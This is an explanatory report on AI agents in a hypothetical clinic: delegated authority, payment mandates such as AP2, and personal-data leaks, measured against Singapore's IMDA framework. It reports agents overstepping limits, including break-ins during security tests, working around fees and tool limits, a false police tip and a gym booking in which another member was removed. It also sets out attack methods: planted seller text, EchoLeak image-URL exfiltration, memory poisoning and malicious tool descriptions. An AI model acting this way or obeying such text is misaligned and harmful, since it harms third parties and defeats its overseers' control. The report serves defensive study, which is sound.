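Software usually grants access based on who the user is. The clinic's records system gives each doctor, nurse and receptionist a login with a fixed list of rights. IMDA describes several ways this arrangement fits agents badly.

A fixed list of permissions can't change as the agent's task changes. The booking agent needs a patient's record only for the minute or two it spends on that patient's email, and it doesn't need anyone else's. An ordinary login gives it access to the same records all day, whichever patient has emailed. The clinic must therefore give the agent either far more access than it needs at any moment or too little to do its job. IMDA writes that agents in complex settings need fine-grained permissions that can change with the context, the risk and the objective.

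Agents also serve several people at once. Suppose a doctor may open test results but not billing files, a receptionist may open billing files but not test results, and both may use the calendar. If the agent holds all three rights, the doctor can use it to open billing files and the receptionist can use it to open test results. If it holds only the rights they share, it can open only the calendar. The sensible solution is for the agent's rights to change with the person asking. But the records system then has to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for, and current systems typically authenticate a single individual.

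An agent can also pass too much authority to its sub-agents. On a busy morning, the booking agent might create forty helpers, one for each patient. If each helper inherits all the booking agent's permissions, all forty can open the whole patient list, and the log may no longer show who made the original request. IMDA advises that authorisations should generally be non-transferable and expire after a set time or session. Each helper would then need its own narrow permission, such as access to one patient's appointments until the booking is finished.

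IMDA's rule of thumb for delegation is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The receptionist can't authorise the agent to open test results that she can't open. The organisation should also keep a clear record of what each user delegated.

The rule is sound, but it only sets an upper limit on what a user can grant. A practice manager with full access could give an agent full access, so the clinic still needs least privilege. The rule also covers only permissions that users set, and IMDA accepts that an agent may have others because of its role. For example, the booking agent can write to the calendar, which a patient can't do directly. A patient who steers the agent with a cleverly worded email doesn't break the rule, because the email grants no permissions. Preventing this requires something like the principle David C relayed, which reduces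 the agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text.

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation tie it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Logs should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. A central register should track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs. These measures fail if staff lend agents their own passwords, a practice that worried the OpenID Foundation, because the logs will then attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

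IMDA presents these as interim practices while the industry develops better tools, for example by building OAuth 2.1 into MCP. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

IMDA's summary of the main changes in version 1.5 does not list the identity rules. The additions most relevant to authority are the wording about explicit instructions, a warning that deployers may have limited control over agents from outside suppliers, and some of the case studies. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's system by default, because actions across platforms may not have been tested exhaustively. Dayos, which sells business automation, lets its IT agent handle access requests but not modify permissions. This limit seems wise, since an agent that can modify permissions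 might expand its own.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI developers testing their agents asked them to carry out an attack, but the agents attacked the wrong targets. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, a standard computer security exercise in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine.

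On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Chee, the agents did this to complete an assigned task, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told journalists that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website a few months earlier, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). In October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, mentioned an experimental OpenAI agent that had reached non-public information in an Australian government system, apparently the same case.

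The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases. Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth case and revised the explanation.

| Claude model | What it did | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
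|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public registry | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that the internet was a simulation, and continued |
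| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the other cases, on a preliminary assessment | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

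In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open. The task called for an attack, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. This makes it hard to judge the actions by what the agent had permission to do, which is the same problem as with the cancelled appointment, on a much larger scale.

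In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend). It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuit of the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

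The change rested partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When the signs that the internet was real became clearer, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped during the original incident, which had seemed hopeful in July, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

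Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. This suggests that some of these actions happen because nothing tells the agent whether it has authority. A deployer can fix that by adding a sentence to say so, but Mythos 5's behaviour is a reason not to rely on that sentence alone.

The open connection can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

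Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic found that one set of these safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. A clinic's booking agent will probably not attack strangers' servers, and the clinic can learn more from milder cases in which nobody asked for an attack.

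### Workarounds in everyday tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got round limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the cases much less severe than the break-ins and said that they had minimal real-world impact.

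Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes what the models were doing. Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a way to run commands on the university's server. These were everyday requests, much closer to office work than to a hacking exercise.

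Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The model treated the fee like a technical fault, when it was someone's decision about access.

The police form is a different kind of failure. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip from an invented witness who might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

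The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police received a false statement regardless of the model's motive. Anthropic says the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, which may well be true. The case also shows why a list of prohibitions is a poor way to define an agent's authority. The clinic would do better to list the few forms its agent may submit and have software block the rest.

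Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough.

### The gym booking

The Australian gym case happened in real use, not in a test. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) identifies the user as Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company who was running OpenClaw with a Claude model. He asked the agent for a place in a popular morning class, and it used the flaw in the gym's software to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

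凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Australian broadcaster's story, gives a fuller account. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether there was any way to move up. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved him to third. He told it to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it then drafted a report of the flaw and sent it to the software company.

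Andrew had asked a question and may have expected only an answer. He had no right to remove another member, so under IMDA's rule of thumb he couldn't have given that right to an agent. The gym's software let the agent remove the member anyway. An approval step before any change to another person's booking would have prevented the harm, and so would a properly secured booking system.

*Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) reports the agent's own explanation that it had acted to test its capabilities. Anthropic's mistake in July is a good reason to give this explanation little weight. A model's account of its motives is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the action.

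### How often does this happen?

The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulated challenge, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

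These figures differ so much because they measure different things. The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed, in July, that Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of them probably gave it no reason to look beyond the exercise. Anthropic designed the recreated challenge so that the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Neither figure is the chance that a clinic's agent will overstep its authority in ordinary work.

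*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and sub-agents escalating their permissions equally rarely. These figures come from general monitoring rather than a purpose-built test, and they exclude any cases the monitoring missed. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need dozens for one task. If the clinic's agent produced 1,000 a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean one circumvention every ten days. The true rate could be far lower, or higher with a different model and worse-written instructions.

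All of this evidence depends on incidents being detected, and detection is unreliable. The first two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6 in its first search. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. People learned of the gym case because the user was paying attention.

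After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This is decent evidence that its models rarely do anything so serious in its own testing and training. The search does not show how often milder actions occur, such as the police tip, or how agents behave when other companies have connected them to their own calendars and databases. A clinic that wants to know how often its agent oversteps will have to search its own logs, which will be useful only if they record which agent acted and for whom.

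## How could an agent make a payment nobody approved?

The clinic's log may record which agent acted and for whom, but the bank never sees it. When the agent pays for something, the bank sees little more than a card number, an amount and a payee. An unauthorised payment differs from other unauthorised actions only in that another organisation carries it out and the clinic may not get the money back.

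### From request to settlement

Suppose the clinic also lets its agent buy supplies, and the practice manager types "we're low on gloves, get the usual". The agent reads suppliers' listings, chooses a product and asks the supplier for a total. It then finds the clinic's stored card and submits the payment. The card's issuer checks the card and approves the charge (authorisation). The money later moves to the supplier's bank (settlement).

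A 2026 IMF note divides agent payments into three similar layers: forming an intent, authorising and controlling the payment, and settling it. Much of what can go wrong with the gloves happens in the first layer, before the bank is involved.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The agent orders ten cartons instead of ten boxes | A large order from a regular supplier |
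| Choosing a product | Text in a seller's listing steers the agent to a dearer brand | An ordinary order |
| Building the order | The order gains a monthly subscription | A slightly higher amount |
| Finding the payee | A scammer's email gives "new bank details" for the supplier | A transfer to a new account |
| Submitting the payment | The confirmation gets lost and the agent pays again | Two orders for gloves |
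| The bank's check | A thief uses login details that the clinic gave the agent | A valid login |

An agent can pay twice for the same purchase despite an old safeguard against duplicate payments. Payment software usually attaches a unique reference to each payment, and the payment company ignores a second request with the same reference. A conventional program reuses the reference when it retries, but an agent that starts the whole purchase again may get a new one, so the payment company treats the second order as separate.

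### Why valid credentials hide the problem

Banks check whether a payment comes from the customer, mostly through credentials such as a password or card number. An agent with the clinic's card passes that check even if it buys the wrong gloves or buys gift cards for a scammer. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

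The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has the same concern. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said on 19 November 2026 that a bank doesn't know whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions, according to *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026). Some people have given agents the logins to their financial accounts, in which case the bank may not even know that an agent is involved. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) quotes Chia as saying, "I would not advise giving personal agents such access."

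The clinic may notice the mistake only after the money has gone. How easily it can recover the money depends on how it paid. Card networks let customers dispute a charge, but the clinic would have to explain why a charge made by its own agent with its own card was unauthorised. An instant bank transfer is harder to undo because the recipient may have emptied the account before anyone complains. Even a friendly supplier may refuse to take back gloves it has delivered.

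### What the framework recommends for payments

In version 1.5, IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, along with permanently deleting data and sending communications. It also suggests that users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, because people differ in how much risk they will take. It recommends standardised protocols for the transaction itself, where they apply. It tells organisations to prioritise financial transactions when they monitor agents, and not to use OpenClaw out of the box in critical systems that handle such transactions.

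These recommendations are not fully consistent. If payments need approval because they are irreversible, a S$50 payment needs it as much as a S$500 one. But IMDA's scale of human involvement includes agents that stop for approval only when a payment exceeds a preset amount. Such a limit makes sense as a decision about how much the clinic is willing to lose without anyone checking, but the agent and the bank can't use it to determine which small payments are right.

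### What a S$200 limit lets through

Under the clinic's S$200 approval limit, the agent could still collect a S$500 deposit without approval by splitting it into two charges of S$200 and one of S$100. Even an agent that isn't malicious might think of this by itself if it treats the limit as an obstacle to its task, as Claude treated the database fee.

The limit also doesn't restrict the number of payments. If a fault makes the agent charge S$200 every minute for ten hours overnight, it will make 600 charges totalling S$120,000, none of which needs approval.

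A daily limit on total charges would help. If the clinic normally takes 40 deposits of S$50, or S$2,000 a day, it might set the limit at S$2,500 to allow for busy days. The overnight fault would then cost at most S$2,500 before the payment software blocked further charges. On an ordinary day, though, the spare S$500 would leave room for ten wrong charges of S$50. If nobody noticed for 20 working days, there would be 200 wrong charges, totalling S$10,000.

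The clinic could add a rule that each appointment gets one deposit of exactly S$50, charged to the card of the patient who booked it. This would stop split payments and duplicates, but not the mistake with the two patients who share a name, because the appointment, the record and the card all belong to the same wrong patient. A receptionist who had to approve every charge could catch that mistake, but she would have 40 requests a day and might stop reading them.

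### How a signed payment mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to give banks and sellers better evidence than a valid card number. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user authorised, signed with a cryptographic key so that anyone who checks them can detect a change. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how version 0.2, released in April 2026, handles a purchase when the user is present. For the gloves, it would work like this:

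1. The agent and the supplier put together an order, and the supplier signs the final version.
2. The agent asks the clinic's digital wallet which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the supplier that the manager authorised this order, and the Payment Mandate tells the wallet and the payment companies that she authorised this amount. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
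4. A separate approval screen shows the mandates to the manager. If she agrees, the system signs them.
5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the order it signed, then takes the payment.
6. The supplier and the payment company return receipts, which the parties can keep as evidence.

If the manager doesn't want to be present for every order, she can sign open mandates in advance that set conditions, such as gloves only, from two named suppliers, for no more than S$120. The open mandates also identify the agent's key. When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs the final mandates with that key and submits them with the open ones. The wallet and the supplier must each check that the order meets her conditions.

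AP2 also limits repeated payments. A final mandate should work only once, and an open mandate can cover several purchases only if its terms allow repeats and the running total stays within budget. These rules are stronger than the clinic's limit on single charges, provided the manager sets a budget and the other parties enforce it.

OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which IMDA names in a footnote, relies more on a restricted payment token. In the version that OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, the shopper confirms the order in ChatGPT. The seller then receives a token that works only for that seller and that checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. A thief could do much less with this token than with a card number. But the token only limits what the seller can charge, and is not a signed statement of what the shopper wanted.

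### What the signature leaves unproved

A valid AP2 mandate is good evidence that someone with the right key approved a particular order and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not show that the manager read the screen carefully, or that the gloves were the ones she meant. If she signed in advance, the mandate shows that the order met her written conditions, but she may have forgotten to require latex-free gloves.

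The record is still useful in a dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's records can show what information each participant received. The clinic and the supplier could then establish that the agent saw a listing for latex gloves and that the manager approved it, but they would still have to argue about who pays.

AP2's designers don't expect the agent to be trustworthy. Their security documentation, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and the design relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the damage. But whoever builds the agent has to fill in those conditions. Google supplies two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users sets a price range and a list of permitted payees, while the one for users who are present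 leaves the conditions empty.

Another gap is that the agent looks up payment methods before anyone has signed a mandate for the order, so no mandate can limit that lookup. If the agent requests another customer's cards from the wallet, it exposes them even if no purchase follows.

### Experiments on agents that buy things

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether sellers could exploit these gaps. They built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded twice. The study used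 one shopping task and one model, so it shows that such attacks can work but not how often they would work elsewhere.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on Google's unmodified sample code, with invented customers and sellers.

| What the seller's text did | Success rate | What a check of the records could find |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials | A request naming the wrong customer |
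| Told the agent to alter the order | 56% of 50 trials | An extra item, a changed price or a wrong total |
| Made a claim about stock or product range that favoured a dearer item | 73.3% of 90 trials | Nothing, because the item and price match the listing |

The claim about stock is the biggest problem for training models to ignore planted instructions, because it contains no instruction. A seller might write that the cheaper gloves have been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive ones. The agent then buys the more expensive gloves, as a sensible buyer would if the claim were true.

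The rates depend heavily on the model and the wording. The instruction attacks ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the 73.3% rate comes from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, the stock claim worked only 23.3% of the time. The researchers also improved their wording over several rounds, which raised the payment lookup's success rate from 32% to 60% and then to 90%. The final figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker facing an agent without added defences.

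The stock claim succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across seventeen Google models, 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. So a model can learn to resist such claims, but the clinic can't easily tell which models have. In a separate comparison of the payment lookup, two models at the same price failed 95% and 85% of the time, while one of Google's open models failed 5% of the time.

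The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant, which rejected the seller's strongest sentence in all 8 trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it found the same sentence on a web page. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 out of 12 trials, and a page without such a sentence never changed the recommendation. The tests measured only recommendations, so no money moved. A shopper who still had to approve the order might have noticed the price, though she would probably have read the same false explanation for it.

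Louck and colleagues then built a defence that compares the order with what the seller displayed and stops the agent from naming another customer in a lookup. It blocked the forged lookups and altered orders without blocking legitimate ones. But it accepted all 68 orders in which a stock claim had influenced the agent's choice, because those orders matched what the seller displayed. In such cases, the defence can only ask the user about spending that the original request didn't authorise. If the user states a budget at the start, the system doesn't need to ask about legitimate purchases within it. This is a good argument for IMDA's user-set limits, although the agent could still be misled into buying a more expensive box of gloves that fits the budget.

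An agent can also buy badly when nobody is attacking it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for Mexican food or building work, asked questions, compared offers and paid with simulated money. All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a slow one. One small model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without any criteria for choosing.

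The same study tested sellers' tricks, including invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions. Planted instructions often sent all the payments to the dishonest seller when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the 2026 results on stock claims suggest that many newer models still have the problem.

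All these results come from test systems. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats, rated eight high-risk in at least one setup, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3's payroll system keeps salaries and account numbers away from its agent and also limits the agent's authority to pay. According to the company's own account in version 1.5, its human resources director issues a signed credential before each monthly run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the most the agent may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Sealed hardware enforces these limits and records each step in a log designed to resist tampering.

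This is similar to an AP2 open mandate because a person states the conditions in advance and something other than the language model enforces them. It suits payroll because the company knows nearly all the payees and amounts before the run starts. A shopping agent, by contrast, has to choose among sellers it may never have dealt with.

The ceiling still leaves some room for error. If base salaries came to S$200,000 and the margin were 5%, the agent could approve up to S$10,000 in mistaken expense claims without exceeding the ceiling, as long as each claim met the rules. If a scammer had persuaded someone to change an employee's bank account before the run, the hardware might protect the wrong account number, and the salary would be paid into that account. The case study gives no error rates or results from outside testers, so it is useful as a design but doesn't show how well the system works.

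### Who bears the loss?

Singapore's main rules on unauthorised and mistaken electronic payments are MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines. They cover accounts held by individuals and sole proprietors, according to MariBank's *E-Payment User Protection Guidelines*. They would not cover a clinic run as a company, which would have to rely on its contracts with its bank, its suppliers and the firm that provided the agent.

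A patient's personal account may be covered. Standard Chartered's *Important Information on the E-Payments User Protection Guidelines* explains that customers are not liable for losses caused by the bank. If an independent third party caused the loss, customers who met the required duties are not liable for a loss of S$1,000 or less, but are liable for a loss above that. UOB, another bank, tells customers they bear losses caused mainly by an account user's recklessness. Its notice covers savings and current accounts but not credit or debit cards.

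These categories are hard to apply to an agent. Suppose a patient gives a personal agent her banking login and it sends S$800 to the wrong clinic. She might call the agent's maker an independent third party. The bank might reply that she chose the agent, gave it permission to pay and shared a password she should have kept secret. If the bank is right, the S$1,000 protection may not help her. Chia's warning may also make it easier to argue that sharing the login was reckless.

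The Shared Responsibility Framework is narrower still. As MAS and IMDA proposed it in 2023, it covers phishing scams, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023). Under the proposal, a bank that failed in its duties pays first, then a telecoms company that failed in its own, and the consumer bears the loss if both met their duties. An agent that misreads an instruction or believes a seller's stock claim hasn't fallen for phishing in the usual sense.

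Singapore's agencies have not resolved this uncertainty. A joint advisory of 6 November 2026 warned that users may be liable for what their personal agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*, 2026). Two weeks later, Chia asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Goh reports no answer from him.

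MAS has been clearer about AI that banks use themselves. Its October 2026 guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when another company built or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This seems to cover a bank's own payment assistant, but it is less clear that it covers a customer's own agent.

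MAS is also working on ways to prevent the loss. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before the action takes effect, and participants have tested them in payments, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect.

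MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol for the next phase. Through it, a bank would learn the agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and instructions, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel, so the customer would no longer have to share a password. MAS will also set up a sandbox in which agents make payments with digital money such as stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. Staff at MAS and IMDA have explored a similar design in a personal capacity. In *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, See and Tan (2026) look for safeguards that still work when no person is continuously watching.

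### Have people lost money?

Publicly documented losses are much harder to find than warnings. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* that a group of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The warning comes from companies that may have to refund customers, and it doesn't establish how much money agents have already lost.

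The experiments can't fill this gap, because a 90% success rate against a sample agent doesn't measure how many sellers plant such text or how many real agents can pay without approval. Bank records may not fill it either. If a customer shares a login and the agent pays a scammer, the bank will probably record ordinary fraud, and if the agent buys the wrong gloves, the bank may not record a problem.

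## How can an agent expose or steal personal data?

IMDA describes two ways an agent can expose personal data. An attacker may exploit the agent to get at private information, or the agent may disclose information because it fails to recognise it as sensitive. A leak can be harder to notice than a misdirected payment, which changes someone's balance. If an agent sends out a patient's record, the copy in the clinic's system stays unchanged, and the clinic may never notice.

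An agent can leak personal data without an attacker, by giving a helpful answer. Suppose a patient asks why her appointment has moved, and the agent explains that Mr Goh needed the slot for his chemotherapy. The explanation is true, but it reveals to a stranger that Mr Goh has cancer.

Some cases fall in between, because people ask for information they shouldn't get. A man who emails a clinic to check the time of "my wife's appointment" may be her husband trying to help, or someone she has left. His email contains no planted instructions, so a filter for malicious text won't flag it. The clinic has to decide whether he is entitled to an answer, and the agent has to apply that decision.

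In version 1.5, IMDA adds that agents can wrongly modify data as well as leak it. Suppose a patient writes that she has stopped taking a blood thinner, and the agent updates the record of another patient with the same name. A doctor may then prescribe the wrong drug to the second patient, who still takes the blood thinner. Unlike a leak, this error can be undone if the clinic notices in time and has kept a copy of the old entry. IMDA advises deployers not to let agents write to tables in sensitive databases unless strictly required. The booking agent has to write to the calendar but has little reason to write to medical records, so the clinic would lose almost nothing by following this advice.

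### Paths out of the clinic's records

A read-only tool can still expose personal data. An agent may need only the date of a patient's last visit, but the records tool may be designed to return the whole file. The diagnosis is then in the agent's context, and the agent can repeat it anywhere it writes. This can expose the diagnosis even within the organisation. If the agent titles a calendar entry "Tan Mei Ling, HIV review", everyone who can see the calendar learns the diagnosis, including a cleaner checking which rooms are free.

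An agent's stored memory can carry data from one conversation into another. A patient might ask the clinic not to phone her at home because her family doesn't know she is pregnant, and the agent might save this as a note. When her husband later asks about his own appointment, the agent might retrieve its notes on the household and mention the pregnancy in its reply. IMDA warns that the risk is higher when an agent can keep sensitive data across sessions.

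An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's memory, which IMDA calls memory poisoning and lists among the common threats. If the agent saves a note from an attacker's email saying that all confirmations should be copied to a certain address, it will keep following that note after the clinic has deleted the email.

Data in an agent's memory is also hard to withdraw. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri says that an agent with access to a credit card takes in all the past transactions within seconds. The user can cut off access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. OpenAI lets users stop its "dots" agents from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what an agent received earlier.

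Agents that work together also share context. In the larger clinic, the agent that handles money needs only a patient number and an amount. If the agent that reads messages passes on the whole conversation, the money agent also receives the symptoms. IMDA warns that sensitive data may then end up in logs or with a less secure agent. But IMDA also recommends recording each step so that the organisation can find out what went wrong. A detailed log of the clinic's agent will contain much of what is in the patients' files, and the technicians who read it may have no right to open those files.

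An untrusted MCP server is dangerous because the agent hands it data voluntarily. Suppose the clinic reaches its payment company through a server that somebody else runs:

1. The server gives the agent a description of its payment tool, including the information each call must contain.
2. The model reads the description as part of its context. A malicious description could ask for the patient's name, record number and diagnosis "for verification".
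3. The agent looks these up and includes them in the call.
4. The server takes the payment as expected and keeps a copy of everything else.

The records system receives only a valid request from the clinic's own agent. If the server's software runs on the clinic's computers, it may also be able to read files that the agent never opened. IMDA recommends that agents use only servers on an approved list, and that deployers run any code in a sandbox. The list keeps out unknown servers, but after the clinic approves a server, its owner can change the software or an attacker can break into it.

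### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

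The employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email. Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages, because displaying its answer was enough to leak the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that anyone carried it out.

### How often do planted instructions work?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, and they vary widely by task. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

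Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts against that model succeeded 0.43% of the time in the same kind of computer-use test. In a browser test without safeguards, one attack in 148 (0.68%) succeeded. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Digital Applied (2026) cites the same report for coding, where attacks that adapt to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

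Even a 0.4% success rate matters, because an attacker can send the clinic 200 emails at almost no cost. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The real figure is probably lower, because attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.6's single-attempt rate of 17.8% would have made success almost certain within 25 attempts, yet in more than a fifth of the cases all 200 attempts failed. Repeating an attack seems to work quickly in some situations and not at all in others.

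These figures come from a developer's tests of its own models, and a success means that the agent followed the planted instruction, not that it gave away a patient's file. They are only a rough guide to other models, because results varied widely between models in the payment tests by Louck and colleagues. A clinic that buys its booking agent from a supplier may not know which model the agent uses or when the supplier changes that model.

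### Leaks in routine work

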